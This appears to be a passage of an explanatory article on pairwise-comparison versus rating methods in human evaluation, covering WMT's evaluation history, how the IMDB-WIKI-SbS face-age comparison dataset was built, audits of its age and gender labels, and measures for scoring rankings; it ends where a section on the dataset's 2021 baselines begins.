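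They also concluded that disagreement depends more on the format than on the item, because the items that divided annotators in one format were mostly not the ones that divided them in the other (the correlation was only 0.2). This is weak evidence, because with two people per item, whether they disagree is largely luck. Suppose half the items are hard, and two people disagree on 60% of those but on only 20% of the easy ones. Even if exactly the same items are hard in both formats, the correlation will be about 0.17.

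A much smaller study shows how the choice of pairs can inflate agreement in comparisons. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate ten image captions for accuracy and then choose the better-matched of two image-caption pairs in ten other questions. On average, two people made the same choice 95% of the time, while their ratings had a correlation of 0.65. However, the captions in each comparison differed by an average of 2.57 points on a five-point scale, so most of the choices were easy.

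The published answers allow a fairer comparison, because 14 pairs among the ten rated captions differ by about as much as the pairs in the comparison task. Participants rated the better caption higher in 104 of 112 cases on those pairs (93%), and in most of the other eight they gave both captions the same score. In the comparison task, they chose the better caption in 78 of 80 cases (98%). The remaining difference is weak evidence that direct choices are more accurate than ratings, because there were few participants and the two tasks used different captions.

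### Why machine translation moved to direct scores

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest between translation systems and has changed its method of human evaluation several times. According to *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley et al., 2025), the contest began with five-point scales for fluency and accuracy, then switched to relative ranking in 2007 because evaluators agreed with each other more when ranking. About ten years later it went back to scores.

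In *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*, Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016) describe the last year in which ranking was the official method. Researchers from 33 groups saw a sentence, a human translation of it and up to five machine translations, and ranked the machine translations from best to worst. Each ranking of five translations gave ten pairwise comparisons. The organizers collected 569,287 comparisons in all, including those they inferred when several systems produced identical text. Agreement between judges was modest, with an average kappa of 0.357, and kappa was only 0.529 when the same person judged a pair twice.

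That year the organizers also tried direct assessment. Mechanical Turk workers saw one machine translation beside a human one and scored from 0 to 100 how well it expressed the same meaning. The organizers had several reasons for trying this. Workers needed to know only one language, which made the task simpler and opened it to crowdsourcing. Scores could also show how good a system was, while rankings showed only which systems were better than others. And earlier research had found that ranking could penalize a system whose translations often appeared beside strong ones. (The ranking method that WMT had used since 2014 takes opponents' strength into account, which should have reduced that problem.)

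Direct assessment also took less time. The organizers' slides, WMT's *Direct Assessment* (2016), estimate about eight hours of work per system for ranking and two and a half for direct scores. The two methods ranked the systems similarly, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.997 across seven translation directions. Direct assessment became the official method in 2017, according to *Results of the WMT17 Metrics Shared Task* (Bojar, Graham and Kamran, 2017).

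The organizers changed much more than the response format, so this history doesn't show that people rate more consistently than they compare. They replaced researchers with crowd workers, removed the need to read the source language, and adjusted each worker's scores for harshness and spread. They also hid deliberately damaged translations among the real ones and dropped workers who didn't score the damaged ones reliably lower, which discarded about half of the accuracy scores in 2016. The high correlations are between averages over thousands of judgments per system, where individual inconsistency mostly cancels out.

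Scores for single sentences needed far more repeated judgments. The 2017 organizers averaged 15 judgments to get a dependable score for one translation. They didn't have enough judgments for five translation directions, so they converted those scores back into comparisons and dropped pairs whose scores differed by 25 points or less. This left 32,810 usable comparisons from 67,404 pairs of scores for English to Czech.

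### Judging two translations at once

Song and colleagues explain that as translation systems improved, direct assessment began to rank good human translations below machine output. In 2021 WMT adopted a method in which experts mark each error and label its type and severity. Song and colleagues tested whether this method works better when the experts see two translations side by side. Eighteen professional translators worked on news texts from the 2023 contest in three formats: marking errors in one translation, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two. The same three people judged each translation in all three formats. When choosing between two translations, they could also answer "much better" or "about the same". The systems in each pair were close in quality.

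The table shows agreement on which translation was better, using Krippendorff's alpha, which reads much like kappa.

| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Marking errors, two side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Asking translators only to choose raised agreement by at most 0.02. The largest gain came from showing them both translations while still asking for detailed marks. When both translations contained the same error, translators working from Chinese marked it consistently 27% of the time when they saw one translation at a time and 68% when they saw both together. Comparison may therefore help more because people see two items together than because they answer with a choice. However, the translators did the single marking in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so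 some of the improvement may come from experience.

Song and colleagues estimate that plain choices cost about a third less than marking errors. The two methods ranked the systems in the same order for nine of the ten pairs. For the tenth, both forms of error marking found one system significantly better, while the choices slightly favored the other and 37% of them were ties. The translators had apparently missed a small difference when choosing that they noticed when they had to look for errors.

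### What comparisons cost

Pairwise comparison takes a long time mainly because there are so many pairs. In the painting study, experts typically spent 21 to 28 seconds on a pair and 12 to 46 seconds on a rating, so a single comparison did not consistently take longer than a rating. The 108 hours came from having 612 pairs for every 50 paintings. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) notes that most comparisons in a complete set add little to the quality of the final scores. Zhao and colleagues found that half the pairs gave nearly the same ranking as all of them, with a correlation of 0.986, although they tested this on a model's judgments, not people's.

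Evidence that comparing is faster than rating is mixed. Participants in Minni and colleagues' study averaged 9.5 seconds per comparison and 10.2 per rating, but three of the eight were slower at comparing. Minni and colleagues cite another study in which comparisons of artworks took 60% less time than ratings. People can view two paintings quickly, but comparing two long texts requires reading both.

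Comparisons also don't show how good an item is in absolute terms. If two chatbot replies both contain dangerous medical advice, one of them still wins. A system can rise to the top of a ranking because the others are worse, and rankings of two separate collections don't show which collection is better. Zhao and colleagues addressed this by combining comparisons with ratings. For each genre and criterion, they chose up to six paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on, and used them as anchors to place the comparison scores on the 1-to-5 scale. Two standard ways of computing scores from the same comparisons differed by an average of 0.28 points without the anchors and 0.16 with them.

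A single choice also doesn't show how much better the winner is. Minni and colleagues demonstrated this loss of information by training one model on caption ratings and another on choices derived from those ratings. The two models ranked new captions almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.887 and 0.880. The correlation with the scores themselves, which depend on how much better one caption is than another, was 0.908 for the model trained on ratings and 0.874 for the one trained on choices.

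Researchers can recover some of this information by asking how strong each preference is, but people may disagree about what counts as "much better", just as they disagree about what counts as a 4. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, agreement was no lower when preference strength was included, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44, compared with 0.40 for the choices alone.

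## How large comparison datasets are built: IMDB-WIKI-SbS step by step

In 2021, researchers had only a few small open datasets of real votes for testing aggregation methods. Companies owned the large ones, so many researchers used simulated votes instead. Pavlichenko and Ustalov built IMDB-WIKI-SbS to provide a large open dataset while working at Yandex, which ran the crowdsourcing platform Toloka. It has 18 times as many pairs as the largest earlier dataset they list, which has 13,856 pairs of texts to compare by reading difficulty.

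### Choosing the photos

The photos come from ETH Zurich's *IMDB-WIKI*, a collection of more than 500,000 face images from IMDb and Wikipedia, labeled with age and gender. Half of the images show people aged 28 to 45, and men outnumber women by about 1.4 to 1. A simple random sample would have contained few children and few people in their sixties.

Pavlichenko and Ustalov limited the ages to 10 through 70 and drew 75 photos at random for each gender at each age, for a total of 9,150 photos (61 ages × 2 genders × 75). The same person could appear at several ages but only once in each group of 75. If someone had several photos at the same age, the researchers used the one that face-detection software scored highest. Some of the recorded ages are wrong, so a worker can judge a pair correctly and still disagree with the record.

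### Drawing the pairs

The 9,150 photos form 41,856,675 possible pairs. With small collections, researchers can collect votes on every pair, as Zhang and colleagues did for four collections, paying five cents per task on the platform CrowdFlower. At five cents a vote, one vote on every pair in IMDB-WIKI-SbS would have cost about $2.1 million. Pavlichenko and Ustalov instead drew 250,249 pairs at random, or 0.6% of the total, which would have cost about $12,500 at the same price. They don't report what they paid. Each photo appears in about 55 comparisons on average.

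They wanted the comparison graph to be connected, meaning that a path of compared pairs leads from any photo to any other. In a large random graph, the main obstacle is photos that happen to be in no pair at all. If photos have c comparisons on average, the chance that a given photo has none is about e^(−c), so the expected number of such photos among n is

n × e^(−c)

If pairs are drawn at random, the expected number of photos left out of every comparison falls below 1 once the average number of comparisons per photo exceeds the natural logarithm of the number of photos. For 9,150 photos, that threshold is 9.1 comparisons per photo, or about 0.1% of all pairs. IMDB-WIKI-SbS has six times as many, so the chance that any photo was left out is practically zero.

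Pavlichenko and Ustalov wanted a connected graph because the Bradley-Terry model requires one. The model also requires a chain of wins from every photo to every other, which a connected graph doesn't guarantee. A photo that would win 98% of its votes in the long run has a one-in-three chance of winning all 55 of its votes. The dataset has 150 photos of 70-year-olds and 150 of 10-year-olds, so a few photos probably never lost and a few probably never won, which would make regularization or a prior necessary.

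Random selection is an inefficient way to rank items, as described earlier, and it also produces many easy pairs. Because the ages in IMDB-WIKI-SbS are evenly spread, the people in two random photos differ in age by 20 years on average. The gap is more than 20 years in 44% of pairs and five years or less in only 17%.

IMDB-WIKI-SbS was built to test many algorithms, and choosing pairs to suit one of them could have given it an advantage. The drawback of not choosing pairs this way is that researchers can't properly test adaptive methods. When such a method selects a pair, the chance that the dataset has a vote on it is about 1 in 167. Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner (2024) ran into this problem in *Fair Pairs*, a study of how the choice of pairs affects a ranking's accuracy and fairness. They could pair people freely in their simulations, but with IMDB-WIKI-SbS they had to choose among pairs that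 workers had already judged.

### The task and the checks on workers

Workers on Toloka saw two cropped faces and pressed a left or right button to say which person was older. Pavlichenko and Ustalov left out a "no answer" button because some aggregation methods can't handle such answers and dishonest workers might have used it to avoid the work.

Voters had no tie option, so some votes are arbitrary. About 4,100 of the random pairs should show two people of the same recorded age, so neither button is correct for them. Researchers can remove these pairs because they know the ages. In a preference dataset with forced choices and one vote per pair, they couldn't tell which voters had seen no difference.

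Several rules were meant to keep careless workers out:

- Only the top-rated half of Toloka's workers who listed English as a language could take part. The guide that Toloka publishes for side-by-side tasks warns that a filter on ratings can slow down collection.
- Workers had to spend at least four seconds on a task.
- Workers who skipped more than ten pages lost access.
- Each page mixed three regular pairs with one control task, drawn from 200 pairs in which the two people were more than 20 years apart. Workers who failed the control tasks lost access too.

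Control tasks therefore made up a quarter of the work. Pavlichenko and Ustalov don't say how many mistakes got a worker blocked. If one mistake was enough, a worker who clicked at random would have completed two pages on average and left about six regular votes in the data. The chance of passing 20 controls in a row by guessing is about one in a million.

These controls are much better at detecting inattention than poor judgment. A worker who looks carefully at every photo but can't tell a 35-year-old from a 45-year-old would probably pass them all. About 56% of the regular pairs have a smaller age gap than any control pair.

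The job took six hours, during which 4,091 workers gave 250,249 regular votes, or about 61 each. A page took 23 seconds on average, just under six seconds per pair, so a typical worker spent about eight minutes on the job. Together they worked about 530 hours, equivalent to some 90 people working for the full six hours.

Some workers judged many more pairs than others. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tested whether this matters by simulating 50 evaluators who made 5,000 comparisons in total. In the most uneven version, half of the evaluators judged 5 pairs each and the other half judged 195 each. This did not significantly affect how well the true ranking could be recovered. Uneven workloads should matter more for estimating the reliability of individual workers, because five comparisons reveal little about whether someone is careless.

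Workers chose the left photo 125,302 times and the right photo 124,947 times. Pavlichenko and Ustalov had shuffled the pairs, so careful workers should choose each side about equally often. The left photo got about 180 votes more than half, and chance alone would typically cause a difference of about 250. If 2% of the votes had come from people who always chose the left, the excess would have been about 2,500. The even split therefore rules out a strong overall preference for one side. However, random clicking would also produce an even split, as would equal numbers of workers who favor the left and the right.

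### What one vote per pair rules out

Only one worker judged each pair, so the votes can't directly show how often two people agree. Many preference datasets have the same limitation. To measure disagreement over chatbot replies, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two judgments of each reply, which it notes many open datasets don't have.

Based on the recorded ages, the rate at which two workers agree on a pair could be anywhere from roughly 70% to 100%. After correcting many of the age labels, Ahnert and colleagues found that the older person won 81.6% of comparisons. If every pair were equally hard, two workers would both be right with probability 0.816² and both be wrong with probability 0.184², so they would agree 70% of the time. If all workers were instead right about the same 81.6% of pairs and wrong about the same 18.4%, they would always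 agree.

Its position in that range determines whether more votes per pair would help, because a majority vote corrects random mistakes but not mistakes that most annotators share.

Single votes may also put some ranking methods at a disadvantage. Ahnert and colleagues tested GNNRank, which uses a neural network to find items with similar patterns of wins. It did well in several of their simulations, where the same pair could be compared repeatedly, but had no advantage on IMDB-WIKI-SbS. They suspect this is because a single vote can't show whether a win was narrow or decisive.

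Using each vote on a new pair was still a reasonable choice for estimating scores. The theory of Shah and colleagues, described earlier, implies that the precision of the scores depends mainly on the total number of votes, provided the pairs are well spread. But a second vote on 5,000 of the pairs, which would have added 2% more work, would have been enough to also estimate the agreement rate to within about one percentage point.

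### A preference dataset that asks about age

Pavlichenko and Ustalov present their dataset as an answer to a problem in evaluating search engines and recommender systems, where no objectively correct ranking exists. But the question they asked workers, which of two faces is older, has a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues class a similar age task as "subjective" because people may judge a person's age differently. Judgments do differ, but each person has only one age, so a worker who picks the younger face has made a mistake, while someone who prefers the less popular of two website designs may not have.

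IMDB-WIKI-SbS can therefore show how well a method recovers an existing order from votes that contain errors, but not whether votes on chatbot replies measure how good the replies are.

Using age can be defended because testing a method requires a known answer. Shejole and colleagues used the dataset to test how well ranking methods work when some workers answer badly. They added simulated workers who clicked at random, always chose the same side or always gave the wrong answer, and they also tried a mix of the three types. Each simulated worker made about as many comparisons as a real one. They added up to eight simulated workers for every ten real ones, or 44% of the total.

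With the fake votes added, the methods that estimate each worker's reliability lost the least accuracy, while the ordinary Bradley-Terry model became much less accurate. On the original votes, the accuracy of all the methods had differed by no more than about one percentage point, perhaps because the control tasks had already removed most of the bad workers. Without recorded ages, Shejole and colleagues could have measured how much the fake votes changed each ranking, but not how accurate the rankings were before or after.

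Results like these should carry over to preference data where the problem is the same. Someone who clicks at random will do so whatever the question is, and a sparse comparison graph causes similar difficulties for faces and chatbot replies. But the simulated workers were unusually simple. Real workers may become careless over time or put less effort into hard pairs than easy ones.

Results on this dataset are less likely to apply to tasks where workers disagree in good faith. Giving less weight to workers who often disagree with the majority tends to improve a ranking by age, so a test on this dataset favors methods that may suppress a minority's preferences on questions of taste. Age also puts the people in the photos in a single order, so the dataset is a poor test of whether a method can handle groups of workers with opposite preferences.

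The known ages also made quality control easy, since any pair with a large enough age gap could serve as a control task. Shejole and colleagues note that questions with trusted answers are often unavailable and can be costly to use. Without them, people who build preference datasets have to find another way to identify good workers.

### How other datasets handle the same choices

In two much larger collections, people voted on images that have no recorded answer. For *Finding the Subjective Truth*, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024) collected more than two million votes on images generated by Flux.1, DALL-E 3, MidJourney and Stable Diffusion. They ran the study through their company, Rapidata, which sells human feedback on AI output. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) introduce HPDv3, a dataset of 1.17 million comparisons that they used to train a model to predict which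 images people prefer.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Pavlichenko and Ustalov | Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Who is younger, which photo has more people, which event came first, which image is clearer | Who is older | Which image is preferred, more plausible or closer to the caption | Which image is better for the prompt |
| Recorded answer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
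| Items | 39 to 100 per collection | 9,150 | 4,512 | 1.08 million |
| Pairs | 741 to 4,950 per collection | 250,249 | 27,072 per question | 1.17 million |
| Selection of pairs | All | Random | All pairs from different generators, within each prompt | Images for the same prompt |
| Votes per pair | 3 | 1 | 26 | 9 to 19, or one user's own choice |
| Screening | 5 qualification tests | Ratings, control tasks, time limit | Easy validation tasks, time penalty | Test against artists' choices |
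| Tie option | No | No | No | No |

The Rapidata study used 282 prompts, with four images from each of four generators for every prompt. People compared each image with the 12 images the other generators made for the same prompt, which gives 96 pairs per prompt. They never compared images made for different prompts, so the votes can be used to rank the four generators but not to produce a single ranking of all 4,512 images.

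In short sessions inside mobile apps, 144,292 people in 145 countries voted. Each gave about 15 votes on average, compared with 61 for a worker on IMDB-WIKI-SbS. Anyone who answered too quickly had to wait five seconds before continuing. The validation tasks had obvious answers, so like the age controls they mainly tested attention. According to Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen's figures, African voters were overrepresented, Asian voters were somewhat underrepresented, and younger people took part more than older ones, yet the two describe the participants as representative of the world population.

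With 26 votes on each pair, researchers can measure how often people agree across the dataset, but they can't reliably detect a small preference in a single pair. Even if people are evenly split on a pair, the recorded votes will typically differ from 50% by about 10 percentage points by chance.

The results suggest that these choices were much closer than the choices about age. For overall preference, Flux.1 had the highest Bradley-Terry score of the four generators, at 29.86, and Stable Diffusion had the lowest, at 21.99. These scores give Flux.1 only a 58% chance of beating Stable Diffusion, while the older face won 81.6% of the time in IMDB-WIKI-SbS. DALL-E 3 had a 50.2% chance of beating MidJourney. The figures aren't fully comparable, because a generator may win easily on one prompt and lose badly on another. Still, a method that works well on the clearer choices about age may do worse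 on preferences like these.

After finishing the study, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen discovered that 19 of the prompts given to Stable Diffusion had been corrupted, so it produced bland or senseless images. They estimate that this affected about 1.5% of comparisons. Careful voters would have been right to reject those images, so no check on the voters could have caught the error, even though their votes were misleading evidence about the generator.

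Ma and colleagues used a stricter entry test for HPDv3. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs of images, and annotators then had to match the reference choices on at least 16 of 20 randomly selected pairs. Someone guessing would pass 0.6% of the time. But the test could also exclude attentive people whose taste differs from the artists'.

Ma and colleagues report that average agreement, which they call convergence, was 76.5% in HPDv3 and 59.9% in the earlier HPDv2, and they take this as a sign that HPDv3 was better constructed. The higher agreement could also reflect the entry test, or easier pairs, since HPDv3 adds high-quality photographs and newer generators. To train their model, they kept only the annotators' pairs with a confidence level above 95%, along with choices made by Midjourney users. This gives the model clearer examples but removes many of the pairs on which people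 disagree.

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a smaller dataset and handles ties and attention differently. Its 6,858 votes come from people who asked two anonymous AI models to build a website and chose the one they preferred. It removes all ties and keeps only votes from people who spent between one and ten minutes using the sites. Removing ties avoids the forced guesses in IMDB-WIKI-SbS, but makes people's preferences look more clear-cut than they were.

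*WorldJen* (2026), a study of AI-generated video, kept the vote buttons locked until both videos had played for ten seconds. Seven annotators cast 2,696 votes on 750 pairs, between three and four per pair. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), 18 people compared images using a slider whose midpoint meant no preference. They made 42,235 comparisons, about 2,300 each, which is enough to study each person's preferences in detail, but the combined ranking reflects the tastes of only 18 people.

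## Checking age and gender balance against the reference data

IMDB-WIKI-SbS has 75 photos for each gender at each age, according to the records attached to the photos. Software assigned those records, and errors in them can make the dataset less balanced than it appears.

### How each photo got its age

To build IMDB-WIKI, researchers at ETH Zurich started from IMDb's list of the 100,000 most popular actors. Their software downloaded each actor's date of birth, gender and photos, along with the profile photos of people on Wikipedia. They dropped undated photos and calculated the person's age in each remaining photo from the birth date and the year of the photo, assuming it was taken mid-year. If birthdays and photos are spread evenly over the year, about a quarter of the ages are off by one year. This rarely matters, because the ages of the people in two random photos differ by 20 years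 on average.

A more serious problem is that the photo may show someone else. The researchers assumed that a photo with a single face on an actor's page shows that actor. When it shows a co-star instead, the co-star's face gets the actor's age and gender. *FP-Age* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2021) traced many such errors to the face-detection software, which missed faces in poor images. When the software found several faces, it kept the one with the highest score, and it tended to give high scores to large, frontal, middle-aged faces. For example, if a 12-year-old actor poses beside the 45-year-old man who plays his father, the man's face may be labeled as 12 years old.

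The photo dates cause errors too. Many photos are film stills, and a film may take years to produce. *Turning a Blind Eye* (Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker, 2018) reports that some photos are dated before the actor was born.

Choosing equal numbers of photos at each recorded age concentrates these errors at the rarest ages. Suppose a collection has 1,000 photos of real 10-year-olds and 100,000 of adults, and 1% of the adults have a recorded age of 10. Only about 1% of records are wrong, but half of the photos recorded as age 10 show adults. A researcher who draws 75 female and 75 male photos with that recorded age will get about 75 adults. When a person had several photos at the same age, Pavlichenko and Ustalov kept the one with the highest face-detection score, which may have added to the problem.

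### Two audits of the original collection

Alvi and colleagues ran Microsoft's face-analysis software on 150,000 of the IMDb photos. They removed every photo where the software's gender estimate didn't match the recorded gender or its age estimate was more than ten years from the recorded age, which left 60,000. They then trained one gender classifier on the original photos and another on the cleaned ones, holding back 20% of the images for testing. Accuracy on the test images was 75% before cleaning and 99% after.

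Better training explains only part of that gain, because the cleaning also changed the test photos. On the original photos, even a perfect classifier would be marked wrong wherever the record was incorrect. The cleaned test was also easier because it left out faces that Microsoft's software had misread. The 75% figure suggests that at most about a quarter of the gender records were wrong. More of the ages could be wrong, because the gender record is still correct when a photo shows a co-star of the same gender. But not all of the 90,000 rejected photos had incorrect records, since some people look more than ten years older or younger than they are.

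Lin and colleagues cleaned the IMDb photos by identity instead. Their software found every face in the photos on an actor's page and grouped the faces that seemed to belong to one person, never putting two faces from the same photo in the same group. They took the largest group to be the actor, a reasonable assumption because co-stars change from film to film. In 528 cases the second-largest group was more than 70% as big as the largest, so they checked those by hand. Finally, they manually checked for obviously wrong dates. The resulting dataset, IMDB-Clean, has 287,683 photos of 7,046 people, down from 460,723 photos of 20,284.

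To test the cleaning, Lin and colleagues trained six age-estimation models on each version and tried them on KANFace, a separate collection. Training on the cleaned photos lowered the average error of all six models, by two to four years. This is stronger evidence than the jump from 75% to 99%, because the test photos stayed the same.

Grouping by identity also keeps an actor who looks much younger than he is, whereas Alvi and colleagues' ten-year rule would remove him. But the method needs several photos of each person, and most people in the Wikipedia part have only one. Lin and colleagues therefore left that part uncleaned, and IMDB-WIKI-SbS also draws on it. Different clean-ups of the same photos can also produce different collections. *Learning CNNs from Weakly annotated facial images* describes another set of corrected labels for the IMDb photos, covering 311,085 faces of 8,925 people.

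### Relabeling the comparison dataset

Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner corrected the labels of IMDB-WIKI-SbS itself for their study of fairness in rankings. They describe the procedure in the conference version, *Fairness-Aware Ranking Recovery from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026):

1. They ran FairFace on all 9,150 photos to estimate each person's gender and age range.
2. They collected the IMDb captions and listed the actors named in each one.
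3. They looked up those actors' genders and birth dates in Wikidata, a public database, and worked out how old each actor was when the photo was taken.
4. They matched each face to the actor of the same gender who was closest in age. If no actor's age fell within five years of FairFace's range, they dropped the photo.

For a face that FairFace put at 20 to 29, for example, the last step would accept an actor aged 15 to 34.

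This left 6,123 photos, 67% of the original number. Ahnert and colleagues counted 3,430 men and 2,693 women among them, so the dataset, which was designed to be half women, was now 44% women. The women were also younger on average than the men.

Fewer than a third of the original records may have been wrong, because a photo could also drop out if it came from Wikipedia and had no IMDb caption, if Wikidata lacked a birth date, or if the person looked unusually young. If captions or birth dates are missing more often for women, the relabeling could have caused some of the imbalance it revealed.

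The photos they kept may have errors too. *FairFace* introduces 108,501 Flickr photos labeled by race, gender and age group. Flickr photos don't normally come with birth dates, so the age groups are presumably judgments of how old people look. Software trained on such labels can repeat the biases in them. Alvi and colleagues saw this happen with an age classifier trained on celebrity photos in which the women were younger than the men. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women at each age, it tended to underestimate women's ages and overestimate men's. If FairFace also underestimates women's ages, the matching step could drop a woman who looks young for her age or give her face the birth date of a younger co-star.

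### Women judged younger than men of the same age

The men in the 6,123 photos were older on average, so they would rank as older even if every vote were correct. To remove that difference, Ahnert and colleagues kept 2,403 men and 2,403 women, with the same number of each at every age. They then ranked the photos from oldest to youngest using three standard methods. All three placed too many men near the top and made larger errors for women, which suggests that workers saw women as younger than men of the same age. The bias was much smaller than the one the researchers had built into their simulations.

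The result doesn't show whether the workers were prejudiced. Makeup, lighting or retouching may make actresses look younger in their photos, and film producers may prefer to cast women who look young. Any of these would lead a careful worker to the same answer. The result also applies only to photos of celebrities, not to women in general.

Adjusting the ranking to favor women didn't solve the problem. One method, which gives men and women equal total weight, put too many women near the top and made the overall ranking less accurate. The researchers also included more women in the comparisons, but the paper reports the result inconsistently. The main text says this did not fix the underrepresentation of women, while a figure caption says it improved their position.

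Besides the 81.6% win rate for the older person, the paper reports that the "privileged" person, here a man, wins 62.7% of comparisons. That figure doesn't measure bias by itself, because real age differences may account for part of it. The 2024 preprint reported the same figure before the researchers had equalized the ages. If workers were right 81.6% of the time whoever was older, and the man was older in about 70% of the pairs of men and women, men would win 62.7% of those comparisons without any bias. A fairer test would compare men and women of the same age.

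Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, reprints the conference paper, so its figures are not a second measurement.

### Real age and apparent age

Researchers distinguish a person's real age from their apparent age, which is how old other people think they look. Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool (2016) illustrate the difference in *Deep expectation of real and apparent age from a single image* with a 20-year-old whom three people judged to be 28, 32 and 27, which gives an average apparent age of 29. If a worker says this person looks older than a 25-year-old, the vote is wrong about real age but may be right about apparent age.

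Apparent age has its own reference, the average of many guesses. Rothe and colleagues describe a 2015 contest that scored age-estimation software this way, using

error = 1 − e^(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

where x is the software's estimate, μ is the average human guess and σ is the spread of the guesses. An estimate five years from the average gets an error of 0.39 if the spread is five years and 0.86 if it is two and a half. The software therefore loses less when people disagree about a face.

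Lin and colleagues cite a result in which crowd workers who estimated ages from police mugshots were off by 6.3 years on average, with about half of their estimates within five years. Errors of that size would lead to many wrong votes even without careless workers or wrong records. Suppose workers misjudge each face by 6.3 years on average, with independent, bell-shaped errors. They would then choose the older person in 87% of random pairs if ages were spread evenly from 10 to 70. The relabeled photos include more young people, so their ages are closer together and the expected figure is lower. Ordinary misjudgments could therefore explain most of the 18.4% of votes that went to the younger person.

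### Which errors more votes can remove

A vote can disagree with the record because the record is wrong, because one worker was careless or misjudged a face, or because most workers misjudge that kind of face in the same way. Asking more people about the same pair has a different effect in each case.

| Cause of the mismatch | Effect of more votes | Better remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | The majority still disagrees with the record | Check the photo against another source |
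| One worker's mistake | The majority is usually right | More votes and control tasks |
| Bias that most workers share | The wrong answer wins more reliably | Compare groups at the same true age |

If each worker has an independent 80% chance of being right, a majority vote of five workers is right 94% of the time and a vote of nine is right 98% of the time. But if 60% of workers think a 45-year-old woman looks younger than a 42-year-old man, a majority vote of nine will wrongly pick the man as older 73% of the time, and a vote of 101 will do so 98% of the time.

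Votes can help researchers find a wrong age record, although more votes can't correct it. If voters make errors like those in the mugshot study, a photo of a 12-year-old in IMDB-WIKI-SbS should win about 5 of its roughly 55 comparisons, and a photo of a 45-year-old about 30. If a photo recorded as showing a 12-year-old wins 30, the record is probably wrong, even though no pair has more than one vote.

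Another approach is to estimate the bias and subtract it. *Bias-aware ranking from pairwise comparisons* (Ferrara, Bonchi and colleagues, 2024) extends the Bradley-Terry model with a number for each voter that raises or lowers how that voter sees everyone in a group. In its experiments, the model recovered individual voters' biases very well. However, it requires a record of who cast each vote, which many datasets lack. Votes alone also aren't enough to separate a bias that all voters share from a real difference between the groups. If every voter sees women as three years younger than they are, the votes look the same as if the women really were three years younger and nobody were biased. Separating the two requires birth dates or an assumption about how the groups truly compare.

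### A procedure for auditing a balanced attribute

These checks apply to any comparison dataset that claims to be balanced on an attribute such as age, gender, language or topic.

1. Find out how each label was made and exactly what it describes. A birth date and a guess from a photo are both labels for "age", but they describe different things.
2. Check a random sample by hand within each category, using a source that played no part in the labeling. Checking only a sample of the whole dataset can miss errors concentrated in rare categories. If 100 items from a category turn out to be correct, its error rate is probably below 3%.
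3. Recount the categories with the corrected labels. List items that couldn't be verified separately from those shown to be wrong, and run the analysis both with and without them.
4. Look for items whose wins and losses don't fit their label, and check those by hand as well. Don't use the votes to choose the new label, because the votes would then partly be grading themselves.
5. Compare items from different groups that have the same true value. In IMDB-WIKI-SbS, about 2,050 of the random pairs should show a man and a woman of the same recorded age. If the records are right and workers have no gender bias, men should win about half of these, give or take two percentage points.
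6. Report accuracy separately for each group, using pairs with similar gaps. Otherwise a group may seem harder to judge only because its pairs were closer.

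## How ranking methods are scored, and why the winner depends on the measure

If researchers have an external reference, such as recorded ages, they can score a ranking built from votes by checking how closely it matches the reference order. They can measure the match in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which ranking method scores best.

### Three measures applied to five photos

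Suppose photos A, B, C, D and E show people aged 70, 55, 40, 25 and 10. Method X ranks them A, B, E, D, C, which places the two oldest correctly but reverses the other three. Method Y ranks them B, A, C, D, E, which only swaps the two oldest.

Kendall's tau counts pairs:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Five photos form ten pairs. X gets three of them wrong and has a tau of 0.4, while Y gets one wrong and has a tau of 0.8. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and a random one about 0. *SP-Rank* (2026) uses tau to score how well people rank countries by population, movies by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price.

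When some items are tied, researchers can use a version called tau-b, which *LexRubric* (2026) defines as

τ_b = (R − W) / √((R + W + T₁)(R + W + T₂))

R and W are the numbers of pairs in the right and wrong order, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied only in the first ranking and only in the second. In IMDB-WIKI-SbS, each recorded age has 150 photos, so a method that gives every photo a different score can reach at most 0.992.

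Spearman's rho measures how far each item is from its proper place. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places an item is off and n is the number of items. X has two photos that are two places off, which gives 0.6. Y has two photos that are one place off, which gives 0.9. Because the formula squares d, one photo ten places off costs as much as a hundred photos one place off.

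NDCG@k (normalized discounted cumulative gain) scores only the first k places and gives most weight to the highest. Each item has a gain, which in this example is the person's age minus 10. The gain counts in full in first place, 63% in second and 50% in third:

DCG@k = Σ gainᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for places i = 1 to k

Dividing a ranking's DCG by the DCG of a perfect ranking gives its NDCG, a score between 0 and 1. For the first two places, a perfect ranking has a DCG of 60 + 0.63 × 45 = 88.4. Y has a DCG of 45 + 0.63 × 60 = 82.9, so its NDCG@2 is 0.94.

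| Measure | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG@2 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| NDCG@3 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.40 | 0.80 |

X scores higher than Y on NDCG@2 but lower on every other measure, including NDCG@3, because it ranks the 10-year-old third. X would be better for someone who needs only the top two items, and Y for someone who needs the whole order.

### The 2021 baselines on face ages

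Pavlichenko and Ustalov scored two ranking methods on IMDB-WIKI-SbS by NDCG@100, using the recorded ages as the reference.

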